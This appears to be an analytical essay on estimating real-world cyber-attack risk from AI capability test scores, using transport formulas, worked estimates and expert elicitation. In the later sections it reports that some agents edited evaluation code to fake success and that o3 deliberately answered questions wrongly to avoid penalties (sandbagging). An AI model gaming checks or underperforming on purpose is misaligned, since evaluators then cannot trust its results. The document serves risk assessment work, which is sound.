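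An analyst often can't find out what the test conditions were. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the token limit or the prompt. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none. These results come from AI benchmarks of every kind, and tests of attacks may have better documentation. But an analyst who doesn't know a test's token limit can't tell whether it differs from a criminal group's budget.

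### Which differences belong in the model

An analyst can't model every difference between a range and a company, but the transport formula leads to a rule for deciding which ones they can leave out.

Let m stand for the values of the variables already in the model, x for access to the AI system, and d for some further feature, such as whether someone monitors the network. Assume that access doesn't change d and that success rates are equal in the two settings once x, m and d are equal. At a given m, the success rate in each setting is then an average over the values of d, weighted by how common each value is there. Subtracting the test's average from the field's gives the error that the analyst makes by ignoring d:

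error = Σ_d P(success | do(x), m, d) × [P*(d | m) − P(d | m)]

Each bracket is the difference between how common a value of d is in the field and in the test. If every value is equally common in both, every bracket is zero and so is the error. If d has no effect on success once x and m are fixed, the success rate is the same in every term. The error is then also zero, because both sets of proportions add up to one and so the brackets add up to zero. A difference therefore belongs in the model if it varies between test and field and still affects success once the modelled variables are fixed. If both are true, the error can be zero only by coincidence.

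For a feature that is either present or absent, the formula becomes simpler:

error = (success rate with the feature − success rate without it) × (share with the feature in the field − share in the test)

The rule removes many differences from the list. The invented names of machines on a range differ from those in any company but have no effect on an attack. A flaw in a common operating system may have a large effect, but the analyst can ignore it if it is equally common on the range and in companies. A group may obtain its model differently from the evaluators, but perhaps this affects success only by determining which model the group has. If so, once model access is in the diagram, the analyst doesn't need a separate variable for how the group obtained the model. Pearl and Bareinboim prove the general version of this last point, that the analyst can ignore any selection node that is d-separated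 from the outcome.

The date of the attack is a less obvious difference. A test in spring 2026 and an attack in 2027 differ in the AI models available, the software that companies run and the tools that their security staff use. If the diagram contains all three, the date has no effect of its own and can be left out. If it contains only the AI models, it also needs the date to account for changes in software and tools.

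The rule's result depends on the rest of the diagram, where a small mistake can have large consequences. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives an example in which a single arrow determines whether transport is possible. In the attack diagram, the arrow from defences to starting position is easy to overlook. The range starts every run inside the network, so its success rate applies to attackers who have already got in. Companies that attackers get into probably have weaker defences than companies in general. An analyst who reweights the score by the share of all companies that monitor their networks is therefore using the wrong population.

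### The one factor that a success rate informs

In the four-factor risk model, an attack test gives direct evidence about only the probability that an attempt succeeds. The evaluators decide how many attempts to make, so the number of runs doesn't show how often criminals would try. The evaluators are also the only attacker, and the simulated network holds nothing worth a ransom, so the test doesn't measure the number of attackers or the damage per success.

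A model with a high success rate may still attract more criminals. But estimating how many more requires evidence about how people respond when a crime becomes more profitable, and a success rate of 0.6 is equally consistent with a strong response and no response. The cost and duration of a run are more useful for estimating the number of attempts, since they limit how many a group can make.

Murray and colleagues make a slightly different distinction. They think the size of ransom payments is unlikely to correlate much with either of their benchmarks and may not depend on AI uplift at all. But they link the cost of recovering data to Cybench, because its cryptography tasks are relevant to how hard recovery is. In one set of estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they compared a model that matched the best scores of the time with one that had mastered the benchmarks.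 The central estimate for the probability of success nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.4%, while the one for recovery costs rose by only 8%. A language model produced these estimates, so they are weak evidence about real attacks.

### A worked estimate

The following calculation is for the criminal group and the mid-sized company. The score of 0.6 matches AISI's result for The Last Ones, and every other input is invented.

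Suppose that 70% of the companies that criminals target monitor their networks and 30% don't. Write m now for the unknown success rate on monitored networks. The chance that an attack succeeds from a starting position inside the network is then

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × m = 0.18 + 0.7m

The range had no monitoring, so the test provides no estimate of m. This is a complete failure of overlap. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, point out that researchers can't adjust for a variable that fully separates the study from the target. Their example is hospital type, when the study included only teaching hospitals and the target is community clinics.

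*Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two common responses to this problem. The analyst could restrict her claim to companies without monitoring, but that would leave out most of the targets she asked about. She could also drop monitoring from the model and use 0.6 for every company, which is reasonable only if monitoring has little or no effect. The paper instead proposes combining the study with a simulation model that draws on outside knowledge about the conditions the study missed.

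Without outside knowledge, m could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall success rate lies between 0.18 and 0.88. If the analyst assumes that monitoring never helps the attacker, m is at most 0.6 and the upper limit falls to 0.60. Suppose evaluators then add monitoring to the same test range and the model succeeds in 20% of runs. If that rate applies to monitored companies, the estimated overall success rate is 0.18 + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.32. The formula for the error of leaving out monitoring gives the same answer: (0.2 − 0.6) × (0.7 − 0) = −0.28, and 0.6 − 0.28 = 0.32.

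The group also has to get inside the network and obtain the model. Suppose that it gets inside in 20% of attempts, and that there is a 50% chance that it has unrestricted access to the model. Without such access, suppose that 1% of its attempts succeed overall, including the step of getting inside. The probability of success is then

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.032 + 0.005 = 0.037

About one attempt in 27 succeeds, although the model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs on the range. If the analyst has no defended test and assumes only that monitoring never helps the attacker, the probability of success is between 0.023 and 0.065. At 2,000 attempts a year, that is 46 to 130 successful attacks, and the estimate is 74 when m is 0.2.

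The same inputs give an estimate of uplift. A group with unrestricted access succeeds in 0.2 × 0.32 = 6.4% of attempts and a group without it in 1%, so access adds 5.4 percentage points if the groups are otherwise alike. Some groups without unrestricted access may use a public version with safeguards, so this figure isn't necessarily the uplift over having no AI.

### Independence and uncertain inputs

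Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the events are independent, and there are reasons to doubt that they are.

The calculation assumes that monitored companies are as easy to enter as others. If attackers instead get into 40% of unmonitored companies and about 11% of monitored ones, the average is still 20%, but unmonitored companies make up 60% of the networks entered, despite being only 30% of the targets. A group with the model then succeeds in 8.8% of attempts rather than 6.4%, and the overall probability rises from 3.7% to 4.9%. Making monitored companies harder to enter raises the estimate here because the average entry rate stays the same, so more of the successful entries lead to unmonitored networks, where the model does well.

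The calculation also assumes that groups with unrestricted access are no better at getting inside than other groups. This is doubtful, since skill influences both whether a group has access and whether it gets inside. If groups with access get inside 30% of the time and the others 10%, the overall probability is 5.3%. Both corrections raise the estimate, but others would lower it. For example, groups with the best models may prefer large companies with strong defences, where a success is worth more.

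In the next table, the analyst changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The range for the score is the 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 10 runs, and the other ranges are invented.

| Input | Original value | Values tried | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the undefended range | 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 2.8% to 4.4% |
| Share of targets with monitoring | 70% | 90% to 50% | 2.9% to 4.5% |
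| Success rate on monitored networks | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.4 | 2.7% to 5.1% |
| Chance of getting inside | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.4 | 1.3% to 6.9% |
| Chance of unrestricted access | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.5% to 5.9% |
| Success rate without unrestricted access | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.03 | 3.3% to 4.7% |

With these inputs, uncertainty about the score matters much less than uncertainty about whether the group gets inside and which model it can use. A thousand more runs on the range would barely improve the estimate, while research on how often criminals get into companies would improve it a good deal. Modelling each difference explicitly has the practical benefit of letting evaluators learn this before they spend money on further tests. If every input is treated as uncertain, the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 22%.

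The inputs also have to fit together. Reynolds argues that even when each step of an argument has good evidence, the steps may not connect, because one study's result isn't what the next study starts from. He gives the example of companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. He recommends comparing the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period wherever an argument links two studies.

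In the worked estimate, the figure for getting inside might come from firms that companies hire to test their security, which may be more skilled than the criminal group but must follow rules that it can ignore. The score is also a success rate per run, while the risk model requires one per attempt, and a group that fails once may start the model again. If an attempt consists of two independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 84% on unmonitored networks and 36% on monitored ones, and the overall probability rises to 5.5%. On a monitored network, though, a failed run may alert the staff and end the attempt.

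### Knowledge of local causes

The best-known objection to transporting results in this way comes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton, who wrote about trials of medical treatments and social policies. A randomized trial is attractive because it can show that a treatment worked without requiring the researchers to know how, but anyone who wants to apply the result elsewhere does need to know how. In *The Limitations of Randomised Controlled Trials*, Cartwright and Deaton find this somewhat paradoxical, since a trial gets its credibility from avoiding the assumptions about causal structure that its users later need. They argue that if only a vague claim of similarity links the trial to the policy, the trial's rigour does not support the policy.

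Modelling these differences mostly requires knowledge of particular targets. For example, a model that is good at exploiting stolen passwords is a serious threat to a company that relies on passwords alone, but much less of one to a company that also requires a second proof of identity. An analyst can't learn from the model's score which kind of company is more common, or what other such conditions exist.

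Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sharpens the objection by distinguishing three ways two populations can differ. A variable may be more common in one of them, its effect may be stronger or weaker there, or the causal structure may be different. Reweighting adjusts only for how common the variable is. In one of his examples, extra lessons help pupils in one population to follow the class, while in another, pupils who need them suffer from stigma and do worse. Adjusting for how many pupils receive extra lessons doesn't help in this case, because the lessons have opposite effects in the two populations.

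Monitoring could differ in the same way. An alert on the range might reach someone who acts on it at once, while in many companies it might reach someone who receives hundreds a day and ignores most of them. If the model succeeds on half of the real monitored networks instead of the 20% measured on the range, the probability of success in the worked estimate is 5.8% instead of 3.7%. To check this directly, the analyst would need data on how often AI-led attacks succeed against real companies with monitoring, and with enough of that data she would have little use for the range. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle, in which learning enough about the target to justify the extrapolation makes the original study redundant.

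Someone who favours explicit modelling can reply that the circularity affects only some of the inputs. Researchers can find out how many companies monitor their networks, and how often intruders get in, without observing a single attack with the new model. Neither figure determines the success rate by itself, so the score still adds information. This reply is weaker for the success rate on monitored networks. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed comparing only the late stages of a causal process, through which every effect has to pass, so that researchers need to know less about the target. Khosrowi thinks this can help to explain effects that have already occurred, but he doubts that it helps to predict the effect of something that hasn't yet happened in the target population, at least if researchers use only the quantitative observational data that economists prefer. An estimate made before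 a model's release is a prediction of this kind. Khosrowi suggests that researchers consider qualitative evidence, which for cyber attacks might include investigations of past incidents and interviews with security staff.

In *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, Cartwright writes that researchers can justify such assumptions with very good arguments in many specific cases, but that these arguments draw on many different methods and never, in her experience, on rigorous ones alone. She and Deaton also recommend that researchers think about transport when they design an experiment, and investigate the factors likely to vary elsewhere. Running the same range with and without monitoring follows that advice.

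Statisticians have tried to reduce the causal knowledge required. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) develops a Bayesian method that searches for S-admissible variables when the causal graph is unknown. However, the search needs data on the candidate variables, which analysts often don't have for real attacks.

The objection is a good reason to distrust a figure as precise as 3.7%, but a weaker reason to give up the model, because the alternatives require the same knowledge. Someone who uses 0.6 unchanged, or divides it by ten because the range seems easy, also relies on beliefs about how monitoring, access and entry affect an attack, but doesn't state them, so nobody can correct them. When the knowledge is missing, the analyst can still report an interval. But the interval is only valid if the diagram is right, so even a wide interval can be wrong if she has left out a cause.

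### When attackers and defenders adapt

The worked estimate also assumes that real-world conditions stay fixed. The 70% figure describes companies before the new model exists. Once it does, more companies have a reason to install monitoring, and criminals have a reason to look for those that haven't. The capability being tested then changes the population the analyst wants to apply the result to.

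Even publishing a result can change the conditions it is applied to. In Pearl and Bareinboim's cholesterol example, the trial's finding leads manufacturers to sell the new products. If a government institute announces that a model can take over company networks, companies may strengthen their defences in response. The correct weight in the formula is the share of networks that are monitored after everyone has responded, but nobody can observe that share when the estimate is most useful.

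The direction of the change isn't obvious either. If companies respond faster and 90% of attempts face monitoring, the probability of success in the worked estimate falls from 3.7% to 2.9%. If criminals respond faster and only half of their attempts face monitoring, the probability rises to 4.5%.

Adaptation causes a further problem for uplift studies. Such a study gives some people access to a model while the rest of the world stays the same, but a release gives access to many attackers at once, and to the companies they attack. If one group's attack leads a software maker to fix a flaw, every other group does worse. Statisticians call this interference, because one person's treatment affects another's outcome. A study could therefore correctly measure how access affects one attacker and still give a wrong estimate of how a release affects the total number of successful attacks.

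A standard causal graph can't contain a loop in which attacks change defences and defences change attacks. The analyst can avoid the loop by giving each period its own variables, so that this month's attacks influence next month's defences, but she then needs to know how quickly each side reacts. Criminals may also switch to a kind of attack that the graph doesn't include. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) notes that the standard theory requires both settings to have the same variables and the same graph, and to differ only in mechanisms that the analyst has identified. A new kind of attack would violate this requirement, and reweighting couldn't correct for it.

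Adaptation is a problem for every way of using a score, with or without a diagram. An explicit model at least lets the analyst see which inputs adaptation affects and replace a single forecast with several. If she expects the share of attempts that meet monitoring to be between 50% and 90%, she can report a probability of success between 2.9% and 4.5%, or plan for the upper end, much as Bareinboim and colleagues do when they search for a program's worst possible error rate. The choice of 50% and 90% still rests on her judgement about how people will behave. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that specifying a mathematical distribution does nothing to ensure that future interactions will follow it.

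This matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. For the first weeks after a release, when few companies have had time to change their defences, an analyst can reasonably use the current share of monitored networks. For a forecast two years ahead, she has to predict how companies and criminals will respond to each other, and further runs on today's range would help her little with that.

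## The cases for reading a score as a minimum or as an overestimate

Many people who interpret test scores say only that the real danger is at least as great as the score suggests, or that it is smaller, without modeling each difference between the test and the field. This is sometimes enough. If an analyst knew that 0.6 was a minimum for the criminal group's chance of success, she could recommend safeguards without estimating anything else. But well-informed people argue for both readings, sometimes about the same kind of test.

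### The score as a minimum

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that an AI system conclusively shows it has a capability when it completes a task. Evaluators can't rule out that the system is capable of more, because it may succeed where it failed before if it gets further training or better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and feeds the results back to it. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of a certain type. With later scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

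An attacker who has the evaluators' model, and everything else they had, can copy their set-up and should do at least as well on the same task. Better tools or more money only add options. A human partner may add even more. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that published success rates usually leave out near misses, which a person could easily turn into successes. On The Last Ones, for example, a run that stops at step 31 of 32 doesn't count as a completed attack.

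Faults in the tests can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues found that evaluators often count a model's refusal to attempt a task as a failure, and they cite a scoring error in one benchmark that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AISI supported this view in July 2026, warning that developers and policymakers who rely on cheap tests risk underestimating models, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) also supports it, arguing that poor scaffolding doesn't hold back the attackers that policy is most concerned with, such as organized criminals and state-aligned groups, and that anyone can use good scaffolding once someone publishes it. This argument is more convincing for state-aligned groups than for criminals in general, whose skills vary widely.

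### The score as an overestimate

The case for reading a score as an overestimate is that a real attack has to meet requirements that a test leaves out, such as getting into the network, avoiding the staff who watch it and turning the result into money. If a group rarely meets one of these requirements, it rarely succeeds, however good its model is at the rest.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) criticizes many researchers for presenting success on a test as direct evidence of risk. The paper divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A capability test identifies a hazard, but it only partly helps to estimate frequency and doesn't help to estimate consequences.

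To illustrate this, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might put to a chatbot, phrased them neutrally, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate, which is lower than these figures alone might suggest. They argue that such help speeds up known techniques, but that attackers still need technical knowledge to use it and that it doesn't let them attack many more victims at once.

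Their other example is phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal information. Language models write fluent phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre did not record a notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared. Another group that counts attacks recorded a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service offering free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals. Fluency may even have been the wrong thing to test. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately make their messages easy to recognize as scams, so that only the most gullible people reply.

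Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures, and later evidence makes this more plausible. Bengio and colleagues cite a report of a sharp increase in phishing in 2024 and consider it very likely that AI contributed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mostly discuss how many attackers will adopt AI and how much damage they can do. Their argument shows that a score is a poor measure of total risk, but it doesn't show that an individual attempt will succeed less often than the score suggests. They also say that attackers may build better scaffolding than evaluators do.

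Bengio and colleagues address the probability of success more directly, concluding that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into the potential for real attacks. For example, results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code don't reliably carry over to attacks in which it can't. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the narrow tasks in AI benchmarks in general are a poor match for the conditions in which people use AI.

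### The sign of the total

Some evaluators state both biases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that stronger scaffolding would probably raise the model's scores on its hacking tests, but also that real operations are less clearly defined and face active defenders. Whether the score is too low or too high depends on which bias is larger.

To see what each view assumes, imagine turning the test into the field by changing one condition at a time. Write Δ₁ for the change in the success rate when the first condition changes, Δ₂ for the further change when the second does, and so on. Then

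field rate − score = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

If the analyst doesn't know how large the changes are, she can be sure that the score is a minimum only if none of them is negative, and that it is an overestimate only if none is positive. Neither condition is plausible for The Last Ones, so she can't be sure of either reading.

| Change from test to field | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Attackers have better scaffolding or a larger budget | Up |
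| A skilled person guides the model | Up |
| An unskilled person misdirects it | Down |
| Attackers have only a public version with safeguards | Down |
| The attack has to start outside the network | Down |
| Staff respond to alerts | Down |
| The company has more serious flaws than the range | Up |

Skilled operators raise an attack's success rate and defenders lower it, so whether a test score is a minimum or an overestimate depends on the size of each effect. Suppose the success rate on an undefended range is 60%, and a skilled operator rescues half of the runs that would otherwise fail, raising the rate to 80%. If defenders then stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the field rate is 40% and the score was an overestimate. If they stop one in ten, the field rate is 72% and the score was a minimum. The two effects cancel when defenders stop one in four.

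The break-even point also depends on the score. If the model had succeeded in only 10% of runs, the same operator would raise the rate to 55%, and defenders would have to stop about 82% of attacks to bring it back to 10%. If the model had succeeded in 90% of runs, defenders would have to stop only about 5%, because the operator would have few failures to rescue. Other things being equal, a low score is therefore more likely to underestimate the field rate, and a high score to overestimate it. A score of 100% is an overestimate if defenders stop any attacks, because the operator can't raise the rate further.

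The effect of one change can also depend on the others. A fast but conspicuous way of working may help an attacker when nobody is monitoring the network and ruin the attack when somebody is. Whether it counts as a help or a hindrance therefore depends on whether the analyst adds it before or after monitoring. The total effect is the same in either order, but she can't give each change a fixed plus or minus sign and count them. The answer also varies with the attacker and target. The same score may be too low for a state's hackers attacking a neglected network and too high for a beginner attacking a bank, so the average error depends on how common each pairing is.

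Bengio and colleagues conclude that in biology, too, it is unclear whether evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. They report a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Someone who wanted to misuse biology would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures, which suggests that the score overstates the danger. But evaluators usually test one AI system at a time, while a real project might combine several, so the score could also understate it.

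### What a model can do and how often an attacker succeeds

The argument for reading a score as a minimum is much stronger when the claim is about what the model can do. "This model can complete this 32-step attack" is true if the model has done it once. Later failures wouldn't make it false, and neither would finding that real companies have better defences. But "an attacker with this model succeeds in at least 60% of attempts" describes an average over attackers and targets, so a larger share of difficult targets can make it false.

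Barnett and Thiergart expect a score to predict results on other questions from the same standardized set, but they consider it unclear how far a capability shown in one context will carry over to another. Their lower bound is therefore a bound on capability, and people who quote it as a lower bound on the success rate of attacks are making a different claim. AISI made a similar distinction when it reported that Mythos Preview had completed the full attack on an undefended range, but that it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

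A nearly perfect score can be both a minimum and an overestimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of short cyber tests, which take a human up to 12 hours. The institute therefore couldn't determine how much longer a task they could handle, and the upper error bars on its estimates were very large. The result is only a minimum for how difficult a task the models can do, but at close to 100% it is almost certainly too high as a forecast of how often they would succeed against defended companies.

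Even the claim that a model has a capability requires a genuine success. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that changed the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done. Evaluators can say that a success conclusively establishes a capability only after checking how the model succeeded.

For some decisions, it is enough to know the minimum a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that security measures must at least guard against the capabilities that a model has shown. A developer can follow that advice without knowing how often attacks would succeed, but an insurer needs to know that rate to price a policy.

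### Why failure is weaker evidence

A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the evaluators didn't find the way to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart say that no principled method exists for telling whether evaluators have got the best out of a model, and they conclude that tests can't put an upper limit on what a model can do.

Some researchers have drawn such a limit anyway. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models on simulated attacks of increasing difficulty. Some models succeeded when several machines shared one vulnerability, but none managed the more complex attacks. The report concluded that the cyber risk from models at the time had "a clear upper bound", although it also described its findings as a picture of capabilities under specific conditions. By the following spring, Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of The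 Last Ones. It was a newer model, so its success doesn't prove that the older ones could have done more. But even if the limit was correct, it was of little use for judging the risk a year later.

When evaluators fail to get a model to perform a task, that is some evidence that attackers couldn't either. How strong it is depends on how likely the evaluators were to succeed if success was possible. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that attackers could get the model to perform the task, and that their test has a 60% chance of revealing this if it is true and a 2% chance of a spurious success if it isn't. A success would raise the probability that attackers could do it to 97%, but a failure would lower it only to 29%. If the evaluators had worked harder, so that their test had a 95% chance of revealing the capability, a failure would lower the probability to 5%.

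Repeating the test doesn't necessarily help. If the model lacks a tool it needs, a hundred runs will all fail for the same reason. Trying different scaffolding, or letting another team try, is more informative.

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators only have to be better than attackers at finding what is dangerous, rather than find everything a model could do. This is feasible in principle, because a developer can give its evaluators a version of the model without safety training, or let them train it specifically for the task. If they still can't get the model to do the task, that is reasonable evidence that amateurs would fail too. It is weaker evidence about states, which may have more specialists than the evaluators do. The evaluators also lose most of their advantage if someone steals the model or the developer releases it for download. Barnett and Thiergart thought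 the evaluations of 2024 fell short of this standard.

A model that recognizes it is being tested may also perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In an experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer some incorrectly. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Changing the scaffolding can fix a missing tool, but it may not stop sandbagging, which depends on whether the model believes it is being tested.

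One proposed remedy is to train the model on examples of the task until it performs as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work for kinds of attack that people already understand, but nobody can provide examples of an attack that no person knows how to carry out, even if the model can.

Sandbagging makes a model's failures weaker evidence that it lacks a capability, but it doesn't weaken successes as evidence that the model has one. Recognizing a test could also raise the score, because a model that would refuse to attack a real company may agree to attack one that is obviously simulated. Its success would still prove that it has the skill, but it would overstate how readily the model would help a criminal who has only the public version.

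### Coding activity and released software

Evidence about attacks in the field is scarce, so software development is a useful comparison because researchers can observe both the use of AI and the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week of the previous year, when fewer people used such tools.

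Adopting all three generations of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (published versions) rose by only 30%. The researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools, because those tools can't publish releases themselves. Excluding those tools, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

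The effect shrinks at almost every stage. AI agents that work alongside the developer increased the lines of code changed by 741%, commits by 109%, proposals to merge finished work into a project by 65%, and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people still having to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. At 0.25, even an unlimited supply of code would raise final output by only a limited amount. In four large app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in the use of new apps during the first three months.

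The study is observational, so some of the increase may reflect developers who adopted a tool just as they became busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using two products that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other was followed by a 23% increase, much smaller than the increase after adopting AI agents. They also warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

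For attacks, the study supports one part of the case for reading a score as an overestimate. A large gain on one step can lead to only a small gain in the final result if people still have to do the other steps. A model that writes malicious code much faster may not produce many more successful attacks if the group still has to find victims, negotiate ransoms and launder the money by hand.

Demirer and colleagues measured commits and releases in the field but didn't compare them with test results, so their study doesn't show that test scores overstate success rates. SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software, allows a more direct comparison. According to research cited by Kirgis and colleagues, the people who maintain the software would have rejected half of the solutions that passed. But criminals don't need a maintainer's approval, and untidy code that works may be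 good enough for an attack. Unlike most programmers, they also face opponents who try to undo their work.

A 30% increase can still be substantial. In the earlier example of 40 successful attacks and $20 million of damage a year, 30% more successes would mean 52 attacks and $26 million in damage. The bottleneck may also disappear if a model takes over the steps that people now do.

A small improvement can matter a lot when it comes at a bottleneck. In the earlier example of a seven-step attack with six steps at 90% and one at 10%, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time. Making the six easy steps perfect raises this to 10%, while raising the difficult step from 10% to 50% raises it to about 27%. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends that researchers focus on measuring bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly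 lead to more successful attacks.

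## The case for letting experts bridge the gap

Nobody has a data set that pairs models' test scores with how often attackers who use those models succeed. Some risk analysts therefore show a score to people who know how attacks work and ask them what it implies about real attacks. This is called expert elicitation, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

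The case for using expert judgment is mostly practical. Murray and colleagues would prefer controlled studies that compare attackers' success with and without AI, but these are expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, no researcher can recruit a state's best hackers to spy on a weapons manufacturer. Such studies can also test only existing models, whereas an expert can judge what a future model with a higher score would make possible. Publishing their estimates as numbers also helps experts see exactly where they disagree.

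This method is less work for the analyst than explicit causal modelling, because she relies on the experts to account for the differences between the test and the field instead of having to list them all.

### A pilot with five puzzles

SaferAI first tried this in a two-hour online workshop. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a criminal group sends deceptive emails to employees of a large American company, installs malicious software and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the probability that the group creates and deploys the software once the emails have worked. Professional forecasters in another study had put this probability at 25% for a group without AI.

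The experts saw five tasks from Cybench in order of difficulty. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest and 330 minutes on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate.

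Twenty experts received invitations and seven answered for every task. Murray and colleagues then excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The remaining experts put the probability of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that had mastered Cybench.

Much of the uncertainty came from a split between the two groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is much messier than a puzzle and that few criminals would know how to use a model well. For the fourth task, the three remaining experts in the first group settled on 55% or 60%, while the two in the second group both settled on 33%.

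The discussions may have caused some of this split. One member of the first group raised their estimate for the fourth task from 40% to 55% after talking to colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. In the other group, the same person might have lowered it. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

The question stipulated what the model could do, so the experts' disagreement was about how useful that ability would be to criminals. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles of this kind wouldn't help, and that researchers should develop tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies.

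### From one step to nine attacks

The December 2025 report extends the method to whole attacks. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method, removed unrealistic or very similar combinations, and kept nine scenarios. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top cyber unit of a leading state.

In the baseline for the four factors of the risk model, attackers have either no AI or a model that can't solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. The data for the baseline were poor because attackers publish little about their failures and companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputation. As a result, different sources give widely different values for the same statistic. One specialist reviewed each baseline.

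Next, they linked each factor that AI might change to one of the two benchmarks. They generally used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting flaws in working software. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although some of the scenarios begin with phishing.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached, nine took part. Each expert made 50 judgements, estimating ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. Every judgement consisted of four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with an exceptional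 record of predicting events) and made a second round of estimates.

This process takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

They combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. They first fitted a probability distribution to each expert's numbers for each factor. A program then did the following many times: it picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculated and recorded the yearly damage.

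Taking all the values from one expert preserves the connections between that person's beliefs. Suppose one expert expects 10 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, and another expects 100 attempts, each with a 10% chance. The first expects 0.1 successes and the second 10, an average of about 5. If the program picked an expert separately for each value, the average would be about 3.

### Turning a score into a question

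The experts judged models by the hardest task they could solve, but a benchmark score is a percentage. To connect the two, Murray and colleagues had to assume that a model that can solve a given task can also solve every easier one. Real models sometimes solve a hard task but fail an easier one.

The best system the researchers knew of had detected five flaws on BountyBench. The researchers had used AI to rank the tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including rank 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure is imperfect.

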